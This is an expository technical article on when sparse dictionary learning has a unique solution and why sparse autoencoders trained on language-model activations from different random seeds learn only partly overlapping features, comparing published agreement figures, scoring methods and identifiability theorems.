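# When sparse dictionary learning has a unique answer, and why sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree

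## What would it mean for two training runs to find the same dictionary?

Sparse dictionary learning is the task of writing every vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few columns of one matrix, where both the matrix and the weights must be learned from the data. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed it on natural images and sound recordings. Since about 2023, researchers have used a version of it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split a language model's internal state into parts that people can describe.

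Many researchers hoped that the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns would be the parts the model really uses. One way to test this is to train the same SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the results only partly overlapped. Older theorems address when data determine a unique dictionary. Comparing them with the experiments requires a definition of "the same dictionary", and the two literatures use slightly different ones.

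### Activations, codes and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. For each token, each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, the activation, which has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small open model that many of these experiments use. Single entries seldom have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their proposed explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and this works because few features are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) turns the idea into a model of the data, in which every activation is a sparse combination of unknown "ground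 truth" features:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}$$

Here x is an activation with d entries, and the dictionary D is a d × m matrix. Each column of a learned dictionary is called an atom. The code z is a vector that holds the weight on each atom, and its support is the set of atoms with nonzero weight. At most k entries of z are nonzero, where k is the sparsity level. Usually m is larger than d, which makes the dictionary overcomplete.

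An SAE fits D and z together. Its encoder turns x into a code, and its decoder multiplies the code by D. In the TopK SAE, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define it, the two steps and the loss are

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

where b is a learned offset and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU SAE adds a second offset in the encoder, sets negative entries to zero, and gets its sparsity from an extra term in the loss, λ times the sum of the code's entries (an L1 penalty).

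For example, let d = 2 and m = 3, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let x = (1.2, 1.7), which is twice the third atom plus noise of (0, 0.1). Let b be zero and let the rows of the encoder equal the atoms. The encoder then computes 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. With k = 1, the code is (0, 0, 2.08) and the reconstruction is (1.248, 1.664), with a squared error of 0.0036. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4, the code with the lowest loss is (0, 0, 1.88). The penalty shrinks the third coefficient toward zero, an effect that Gao and colleagues criticize in the ReLU SAE.

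With k = 2, the encoder keeps 1.7 and 2.08, and the reconstruction becomes (1.248, 3.364). This is far worse than before, even though weights of 0.1 and 2 on the same two atoms would reproduce x exactly. The error arises because the encoder computes each entry in one step and, with these weights, doesn't correct for the overlap between atoms. A trained encoder has its own weights and can correct for some of this, but it is still cruder than a solver that searches for the best code. An SAE can therefore have a good dictionary and still produce poor codes.

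### Order and scale

No amount of data can fix the order of the atoms or their lengths. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders columns, and S an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales them. Then

$$Dz = (DPS)(S^{-1}P^{-1}z)$$

for every code z, and the adjusted code on the right has exactly as many nonzero entries as z. In the example one can double the third atom to (1.2, 1.6), halve its weight to 1.04 and get the same reconstruction. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, start from this identity, and Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, call a decomposition "essentially unique" if every other one differs from it only by such a P and S. The usual word is identifiable: the data determine D up to the order and scale of its atoms.

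SAE training removes most of the freedom in scale by convention. Some constraint on scale is necessary, at least with an L1 penalty, because halving every code and doubling every atom would lower the loss without changing the reconstruction. The training recipe of *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, resets every atom to length one after each batch. The order of the atoms remains free, which Paulo and Belrose illustrate with a "shuffled" SAE. Permuting the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way makes the weights look entirely different, but the network still computes the same function.

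Giving each atom length one doesn't determine its sign, because −a with weight −2 contributes the same as a with weight 2. Requiring nonnegative weights removes this ambiguity. A ReLU SAE allows no negative weights, and a TopK SAE hardly ever produces one in practice, so S must be positive for both. With unit-length atoms, the only remaining ambiguity is the order of the atoms.

If weights can't be negative, a feature that varies in both directions along a line needs two atoms, one the opposite of the other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lists such pairs as one obstacle to applying the classical theory, which usually permits negative weights and requires atoms to be far from parallel. Requiring nonnegative weights also rules out some competing codes. With k = 2, the vector (1.2, 1.7) above has three exact codes, one for each pair of atoms,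 but only two are nonnegative, because the code on the first and third atoms needs a weight of −0.075. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) gives conditions, for matrices of zeros and ones, under which a sparse vector is the only nonnegative solution, sparse or not.

### Four questions

Discussions of whether SAEs find "the" features tend to run together four things: code uniqueness, dictionary uniqueness, recovery and agreement between runs.

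Code uniqueness means that, for a given D, no two different k-sparse codes produce the same x. Bricken and colleagues call finding the code the inner problem of dictionary learning, and remark that it looks impossible because it requires recovering a long vector from a short one. Sparsity makes it solvable, but only for suitable D. The classical conditions concern the spark of D (the smallest number of linearly dependent columns) or its coherence (the largest absolute cosine between two atoms).

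A dictionary is unique if the data alone determine it. For k = 1, every data vector is a multiple of one atom, so the data lie on m lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one atom. For larger k, the data lie on planes or higher-dimensional subspaces, and unique codes no longer guarantee a unique dictionary. Cohen and Gillis show this with nine points and two dictionaries, each with three atoms in three dimensions. Every code uses two atoms, so each dictionary confines the data to three planes. Each plane of one dictionary crosses each plane of the other in a line, which makes nine lines, with one data point on each. Both dictionaries therefore fit all nine points exactly, and both are invertible matrices, so neither allows a second code for any point. Points drawn at random from the planes of one dictionary would form such a pattern with probability zero, but the example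 shows that uniqueness depends on where the data lie as well as on the matrix.

A unique dictionary does not guarantee unique codes either. Suppose k = 2 again and the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1), left at unequal lengths to keep the numbers whole. The six pairs of atoms span six planes. Enough data on each plane determines the planes, and the atoms are the only directions in which three of the planes meet, so the dictionary is unique. But (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two atoms and also the sum of the last two, so it has two nonnegative codes with no atom in common. Hillar and Sommer avoid this problem by defining a data set's sparse coding as unique only if the dictionary and the codes are both fixed up to order and scale.

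In this example such vectors are rare, since they fill only a few lines within the planes. Nelson and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing a dictionary for which any continuous encoder can be matched by another that reconstructs equally well but picks different supports on a set of inputs with positive probability. The theorem is about that one dictionary, and whether trained SAEs resemble it has to be measured.

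Recovery depends on the algorithm as well as the data. When the theorems of Hillar and Sommer guarantee uniqueness, any method that reproduces all the data exactly with k-sparse codes has recovered the original dictionary. Uniqueness alone does not guarantee recovery, because the loss is not convex and training can stop at a poor local optimum. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they measured to such optima. If the dictionary is not unique, no method is guaranteed to recover it from the data, although a method's built-in preferences may lead to it.

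Experimenters can observe whether runs agree. If every run recovers the true dictionary, the runs agree, provided that m equals the number of true features. With a larger m, runs can recover the true features well and still disagree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic data from 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The mean cosine between true features and their best-matching atoms was 0.95, but between the atoms of two runs it was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the excess capacity: several atoms can match one feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. The gap is also partly due to the averaging, since the comparison with the true features averages over 80 pairs, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160 atoms, including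 the spare ones.

Two training runs can find the same dictionary without recovering the one that generated the data. For example, a procedure that always returned the identity matrix, whatever the data, would give the same dictionary on every run. More realistically, runs may agree because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers find matching atoms in SAEs from adjacent layers.

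Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs fit the data exactly with k-sparse codes and still disagreed, that would prove that the dictionary is not unique. But real SAEs do not fit exactly. For example, the TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one. With an error that large, the runs could disagree because the data admit several dictionaries or because training failed to find the only one, and disagreement alone is not enough to determine which.

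### Measuring agreement

Because order is arbitrary, any comparison has to begin by pairing atoms, and the natural score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest rule pairs each atom of one run with its nearest neighbour in the other. Several atoms may then share a neighbour, and the answer can depend on which run one starts from. The alternative is a one-to-one pairing that makes the total cosine as large as possible, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The mean over that pairing is the matched cosine similarity. For dictionaries with atoms $a_i$ and $b_j$ it is

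$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

with π running over all permutations. Song and colleagues call it PW-MCC. The maximum over π takes care of order, the division takes care of scale, and the absolute value takes care of sign.

The other common summary is the share of atoms whose partner is close enough. Paulo and Belrose pair atoms once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and count an atom as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This is a lenient definition of "the same direction", but the threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same threshold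 to the decoder weights of nearest neighbours. It scores each atom by the fraction of other runs that contain a match.

The mean and the share can give conflicting results even with only three atoms. Suppose run A has the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Run B finds the first two exactly, but its third is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Run C finds none of A's atoms exactly. Its atoms are (0.8, 0, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64), each about 37 degrees from its partner in A.

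| Runs compared | Cosines after one-to-one matching | Mean | Share at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, 0.48 | 0.83 | 2 of 3 |
| A and C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 3 of 3 |

B is closer to A by the mean, but C is closer by the share. Raising the threshold to 0.81 reduces C's share to zero and leaves B's unchanged. Comparing nearest neighbours gives a result that depends on which dictionary we start from. Two of A's three atoms have a neighbour in B above 0.7, but all three of B's atoms have one in A, because B's odd atom has a cosine of 0.8 with A's first atom, which already has an exact partner.

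The choice of pairing rule seems to matter little on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share with either rule, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the two sets of matched atoms nearly identical. The choice between mean and share matters much more, because a mean of 0.8 could mean that most atoms are stable and a minority are lost, or that every atom is somewhat off. Anyone relying on one particular atom needs to know which is the case.

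All of these measures use only the weights. Two runs could learn identical dictionaries and still encode the same activation differently, as in the earlier example of the vector (1, 1, 0), where the two supports had no overlap. Nelson and colleagues therefore compare codes as well. They align the atoms of two runs and then, for each activation, divide the number of atoms active in both codes by the number active in either. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with k = 40, the mean matched cosine was 0.813, but the mean overlap of supports was only 0.398, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 active atoms in common. The pairing may account for some of the low overlap. If a dictionary contains both an atom and its opposite, matching by absolute cosine can pair an atom in one run with the opposite of its true counterpart in the other without lowering the score. With nonnegative codes, two atoms paired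 this way would hardly ever be active together.

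## How much do sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree?

Published figures for the agreement between two runs range from 30 percent to about 80 percent. Part of the spread reflects real differences between the SAEs, and part of it comes from scores that measure different things. Three studies supply most of the evidence. Their main results, all for TopK SAEs, are these:

| Study | Model and site | Atoms (m) | Runs | Matching rule | Result |
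|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, a feedforward network | 131,000 | 2 | One-to-one; encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% of atoms shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward network | 32,768 | 2, later 9 | Same | 42% of atoms shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 3 | One-to-one; mean decoder cosine | 0.82 |
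| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | 2 | Same | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 96 | Nearest neighbour; decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Mean reappearance rate of 0.75 |

A feedforward network is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

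### What the figures measure

Paulo and Belrose kept even the order of the training data the same in both runs. Their figure for Llama comes from a single pair of runs, and they kept it in the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Larger comparisons took too much time and memory. EleutherAI, their research group, reported in a blog post that matching 131,000 atoms one-to-one took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

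Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 percent of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every atom had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each comparison, only about 1 percent (0.58 to the eighth power) would go unmatched in all eight, so the same atoms tend to go unmatched each time. The share of atoms found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

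Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 runs, which form 4,560 pairs, so they needed a matching rule that takes less compute than one-to-one matching. They trained each SAE with k = 64 on 1 billion tokens, again in a fixed order. An atom's reappearance rate is the share of other runs that contain a match for it. They call an atom stable if this rate is at least 95 percent and unstable if it is at most 5 percent. They found that 52.2 percent of atoms were stable and 9.8 percent were unstable. The other 38 percent lie between the two limits, although the researchers write that relatively few atoms lie in the middle. For the overall mean to be 0.75, this 38 percent must reappear in about 60 percent of the other runs on average.

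The mean reappearance rate is also the share of atoms that a typical pair of runs has in common, so the 75 percent for GPT-2 is comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent. Song and colleagues' 0.82 is a mean cosine, so it must first be converted to a share. In two of their TopK runs, 83 percent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. If those two runs also had a mean cosine of 0.82, the share of pairs above 0.7 must be between about 54 and 83 percent. That range includes the 75 percent for GPT-2 but not Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent.

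The mean cosines also show that Paulo and Belrose's SAEs agreed less than those of Song and colleagues on the same model. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, the mean was 0.72 for atoms whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall mean was below 0.72. Their SAEs had twice as many atoms and were trained on a different part of the network, and atoms had to match in their encoder weights as well as their decoder weights to count as agreeing. It isn't clear how much each of these differences matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a mean cosine, the share of atoms above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share for the same SAEs, which at least separates the effect of scoring from the other differences.

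Width may explain the low Llama figure, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added atoms. It also fell as they raised k. But width did not have a consistent effect in the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. When they increased the number of atoms from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The unstable share also varied with depth. In GPT-2 with 16,384 atoms, it was 21.9 percent at layer 4 and 3.1 percent at layer 10.

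Model size is a less likely explanation. Paulo and Belrose saw more agreement in smaller models, but Gerasimov and colleagues found at most 4.2 percent of atoms unstable in Gemma-2-2B, which is far larger than GPT-2. Song and colleagues' score for Gemma is also close to their score for Pythia, despite a dictionary four times as wide. None of these studies varied width, site and training length separately on a model as large as Llama 3 8B, so we can only guess why its figure is 30 percent.

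### ReLU SAEs against TopK SAEs

The studies contradict each other more directly on which type of SAE is steadier. Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found more agreement between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even when they controlled for sparsity. They also cite earlier work in which more than 90 percent of atoms were shared between runs on GPT-2, though with smaller ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same order at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms throughout:

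| SAE type | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
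| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK limits the total number of active atoms across a batch of tokens, rather than the number for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom and sets entries below it to zero.

The ReLU SAEs reconstruct worse at a given sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But poor reconstruction doesn't explain the whole difference in stability. One ReLU SAE explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE and has an unstable share about a ninth as large, though it uses nearly three times as many active atoms (91 versus 32).

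Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite order. They trained seven types of SAE on two models and report the matched cosine similarity of each:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 |

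A Gated SAE computes separately whether an atom is active and how strongly it activates. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it towards one that counts active atoms.

The choice of score can't be the main reason for the conflict. Song and colleagues use a mean and the other two studies use a threshold, and the two can rank the same runs differently. But ReLU stayed ahead of TopK at every threshold Gerasimov and colleagues tried, and a mean score can also favour ReLU. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.78 for TopK on Pythia-160M, the model that Song and colleagues used, with about 32 active atoms for both types. The ReLU SAEs again reconstructed worse, explaining 84 percent of the variance against 90 percent for TopK.

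Width doesn't explain it well either. The dictionaries behind those two scores in *Beyond SAEs* were narrow, with about 3,072 atoms, judging by the counts of duplicated and usable atoms. But Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were very stable with 16,384 atoms, the same number Song and colleagues used on Pythia. Width could still matter in combination with something particular to Pythia-160M or to the training recipe.

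Song and colleagues' choice of settings is another possible cause. For each type of autoencoder, they tried several values of k or of the penalty and kept the one with the highest agreement, which raises every score. On Pythia-160M, the sparsest setting they tried had the highest agreement for both TopK (k = 20) and ReLU. Smaller k goes with more agreement in the other two studies, so this selection probably raises TopK's score compared with a study that fixes k at 64. It doesn't explain why ReLU scored only 0.474, because ReLU's setting was chosen the same way. A stronger penalty might have raised ReLU's score on Pythia, where the best value was at the edge of the range, but on Gemma the best value was inside the range and ReLU still reached only 0.572. Song and colleagues also don't compare the types at equal sparsity, so some of the gap between TopK and ReLU may come from denser ReLU codes.

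Dead atoms are the most plausible cause. An atom that is never active gets no training signal from the reconstruction, so it stays near its random starting direction and is unlikely to match any atom in another run. Song and colleagues report more dead atoms for ReLU and JumpReLU than for TopK and Gated, and the cosines of their matched ReLU atoms cluster near zero. They left out the extra loss term that some recipes use to revive dead atoms, whereas the recipe of Gerasimov and colleagues includes one. In *Beyond SAEs*, the more stable ReLU SAEs had about one dead atom each.

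The explanation requires a lot of dead or nearly dead atoms. If the live atoms matched at 0.82, as in *Beyond SAEs*, and the dead ones at 0.15, roughly what chance would give, about half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.474. Song and colleagues don't give a count, and they also describe many ReLU atoms that are active very rarely and match poorly. One could test the explanation by removing the dead atoms and recomputing the score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* has a simple filter that keeps an atom only if its encoder and decoder weights have a cosine above 0.1. Until someone applies such a filter to the SAEs of Song and colleagues, the role of dead atoms is a guess, though a better one than the other explanations.

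JumpReLU's score rose from 0.495 on Pythia-160M to 0.741 on Gemma-2-2B, which moved it from sixth place to second. This is some further evidence that differences in score come from the training rather than the type of SAE. It also suggests that a ranking from one model and one training recipe is a poor guide to the ranking with another.

Song and colleagues also support TopK with synthetic data, but their comparison may have been unfair to ReLU. They generated 8-dimensional vectors, each combining three of 16 features, and trained SAEs with 16 atoms. TopK atoms reached a mean cosine of 0.97 with the true features, and ReLU atoms only 0.63. The feature weights were Gaussian, so about half were negative, and a ReLU SAE would need 32 atoms, two for each feature. The encoder in their theoretical argument allows negative weights. If their trained TopK SAE did too, only it could represent the data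 with 16 atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that ReLU autoencoders may be steadier because they have no hard limit on the number of active atoms. Their main evidence is that TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, which do have such a limit, are almost equally unstable. This is good evidence that it doesn't matter whether the limit applies to each token or to a batch, but weaker evidence that the limit causes the instability, since the two types have much else in common. Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that extra constraints, such as an L1 penalty, leave fewer dictionaries that fit about equally well. This would explain the results in their table, but they haven't tested it separately.

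### How much agreement would chance produce?

A matched cosine of 0.5 sounds like half agreement, but part of it would arise between dictionaries that had learned nothing. A single pair of random directions has a small cosine, about 0.04 in 768 dimensions, but the nearest of m random directions in d dimensions is closer, simply because there are many to choose from. For large m its expected cosine is roughly

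$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

which for d = 768 and m = 16,384 comes to about 0.16. The exact expectation is slightly lower. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived a more precise version from the distribution of the largest cosine, and it matched simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03 percent for d between 128 and 1,024.

By this standard, even the worst score in Song and colleagues' table is about three times the chance level, and TopK's is more than five times. Chance barely affects the threshold scores, since a cosine of 0.7 between random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 19 standard deviations from zero.

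Liu reports scores as multiples of the chance level, which is lower in more dimensions, so multiples from models of different widths can't be compared directly. In a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with d = 128, the mean cosine between nearest neighbours levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. In Pythia-410M, with d = 1,024, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Liu's widest dictionary had ten times as many atoms as the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill), so it can't have had more than about 10,240 atoms. The formula then gives a chance level of at most 0.13. The actual cosines were therefore at most about 0.63, which means the atoms in the larger model were further from their counterparts than those in the small one.

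Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. They spread evenly over all d dimensions, while real activations and the atoms that reconstruct them have larger components along some dimensions than others. If two sets of 16,384 random atoms were confined to the same 200 dimensions, an atom and its nearest neighbour in the other set would have a cosine of about 0.3. This is twice the baseline, though the sets would share no learned features.

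As a more demanding control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. This network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input text, so an SAE can still be trained to reconstruct them. Over a wide range of thresholds, the SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group, while on the random one nearly all the stability disappeared. So SAE training and the transformer architecture alone don't explain the agreement on the trained model. However, settings chosen for the trained model's activations may suit the random model's badly, and poorly fitted SAEs would presumably disagree more anyway.

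The control matters because automatic interpretation, a popular alternative measure, doesn't pass it reliably. In this method, a language model describes each atom from examples of text that activate it, and a model then tries to predict from the description where the atom will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs on random transformers can score surprisingly close to SAEs on trained ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues also saw high scores on their random GPT-2. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that an atom reflects something the model has learned. Reappearance across seeds is better evidence, although it doesn't establish that the model uses the atom's direction in its computation.

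### Does longer training remove the disagreement?

Longer training increased agreement between seeds in every study that tried it. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grew with training time. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, agreement rose steadily for all seven types of SAE, and it was still rising for BatchTopK when training ended after 500 million tokens. Some of the published disagreement must therefore come from stopping training early.

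A flat loss curve is no reason to expect reproducible atoms, so it is easy to stop training too early. In Liu's small transformer, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes short runs on stored activations in which reconstruction looked finished while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5 percent of the chance level. This problem doesn't apply to the three large studies, whose SAEs trained for much longer and scored far above chance.

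*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Among other things, it measures the fraction of a model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation. In one series of runs, this fraction was 0.945 after 5 million tokens and 0.961 after both 25 million and 50 million. By this measure alone, training could have stopped at 25 million tokens, a twentieth of what Song and colleagues used.

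A likely reason for the delay is that many dictionaries reconstruct the data almost equally well. Once training has found one of them, the loss changes little as the atoms turn towards a common solution, so they turn slowly. None of these papers establishes this as the cause, but it would also explain why Liu found no lasting effect of width. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different widths all reached about the same multiple of chance when trained for long enough, and an apparent limit on the width of a stable dictionary disappeared. Paulo and Belrose compared widths after a fixed number of tokens. Their wider SAEs may have been further from convergence, and the same may be true of the SAEs on Llama, though that is speculation.

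High agreement early in training can also be misleading. Liu tried resampling, which gives dead atoms new weights during training. Agreement jumped to 0.888 by epoch 10, well above the 0.73 that TopK eventually reached without resampling, but then fell below the level of the runs without it. Liu attributes the jump to training dynamics rather than to anything the SAEs had learned. One possible explanation is that common resampling methods point dead atoms at poorly reconstructed data vectors. Two runs on the same data would have many of these vectors in common, so they would briefly share atoms.

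With longer training, the codes may take longer to agree than the atoms do. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that agreement between decoders rose with more training, while agreement in activations and function lagged behind. This is consistent with Nelson and colleagues' finding that supports overlapped little between SAEs whose atoms matched fairly well.

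Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest test, training sets of TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, with everything else as in their main experiment. The share of unstable atoms dropped early and then flattened out at about 8 percent. The share of stable atoms was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. Extra training apparently helps atoms that already reappear in many runs but does little for those that reappear in almost none.

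The 8 percent is for one layer of one small model, with one width and one value of k, and the exact number is uncertain. For what seems to be the same setting at the usual training length, Gerasimov and colleagues give 9.8 percent in their comparison of SAE types and 8.0 percent in their comparison of models, without explaining the difference. That 1.8-point difference is about as large as the apparent gain from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, so there is little clear evidence that the last tenfold increase in training reduced the unstable share.

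Undertraining is therefore a poor explanation for these last atoms, at least in this setting. The remaining explanations are that the data don't determine a unique dictionary, or that training gets stuck in local optima that further training can't escape. Both would produce the same flat curve, so distinguishing them requires a theory of when sparse data determine a unique dictionary.

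## When does sparse data admit only one dictionary?

Identifiability theory starts from ideal data, where some dictionary D reproduces every vector exactly with at most k atoms. The first and easier problem is to find the codes when D is known. The condition that makes those codes unique also applies when D is unknown, along with further conditions on the data.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

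For a known dictionary, the answer depends on the spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, introduced the name, though *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) traces the idea back to 1997. The central theorem is that different k-sparse codes always give different vectors if and only if

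$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

To prove it, suppose that two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same vector. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Those entries are the weights of a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms, so the spark is at most 2k. In the other direction, suppose that some set of at most 2k atoms is dependent, so that a weighted sum of them is zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two combinations, of at most k atoms each, that equal the same vector. (If D has no dependent columns at all, as with an invertible matrix, then all codes are unique and the condition counts as met.)

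In the earlier example, the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) have spark 4, because any three are linearly independent but all four together are dependent. They fail the condition for k = 2, which requires a spark of at least 5.

Duplicating a single atom reduces the spark to 2 but hardly affects the rank, which is the size of the largest independent set of columns. The spark can't exceed d + 1, since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore give every k-sparse vector a unique code only if k is at most d/2.

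Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, point out that the same quantity, computed in arithmetic modulo q, is the minimum distance of an error-correcting code. The factor of two arises there for the same reason. A decoder can correct fewer than half the minimum distance in errors, because the difference between two distinct error patterns of that size has too few nonzero entries to be a codeword.

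SAEs produce nonnegative codes, which are unique under a slightly weaker condition. Two different nonnegative k-sparse codes can give the same vector only if some linear dependence among the atoms has at most k positive and at most k negative weights. For k = 2, a dependence among four atoms with three positive weights and one negative weight therefore doesn't make nonnegative codes ambiguous, although it would if codes could have negative entries.

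### Coherence as a cheaper test

Computing the spark means searching through sets of columns, so people usually fall back on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. A small coherence forces the spark to be large. To see why, give all atoms length one and suppose that p of them are dependent, with weights $c_1, \dots, c_p$ whose largest in absolute value is $c_1$. Taking the inner product of the dependence with the first atom gives

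$$|c_1| = \left|\sum_{j=2}^{p} c_j \langle a_1, a_j\rangle\right| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|$$

so p is at least 1 + 1/μ. This holds for every dependent set, and hence

$$\text{spark}(D) \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}, \qquad\text{so codes are unique if}\qquad k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Bruckstein and colleagues derive the same bound from Gershgorin's theorem on eigenvalues. They also show that the condition on k that guarantees a unique code guarantees that two methods will find it: minimizing the L1 norm, and a greedy method that adds one atom at a time.

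The price is a much lower limit on k, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls the spark test generally much stronger. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be nearly perpendicular. Their coherence is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

For d = 100 and m = 400, a dictionary's coherence is at least 0.087, so the coherence test can prove that sparse codes are unique only up to k = 6 nonzero entries. A random matrix of the same shape has spark 101, which guarantees uniqueness up to k = 50.

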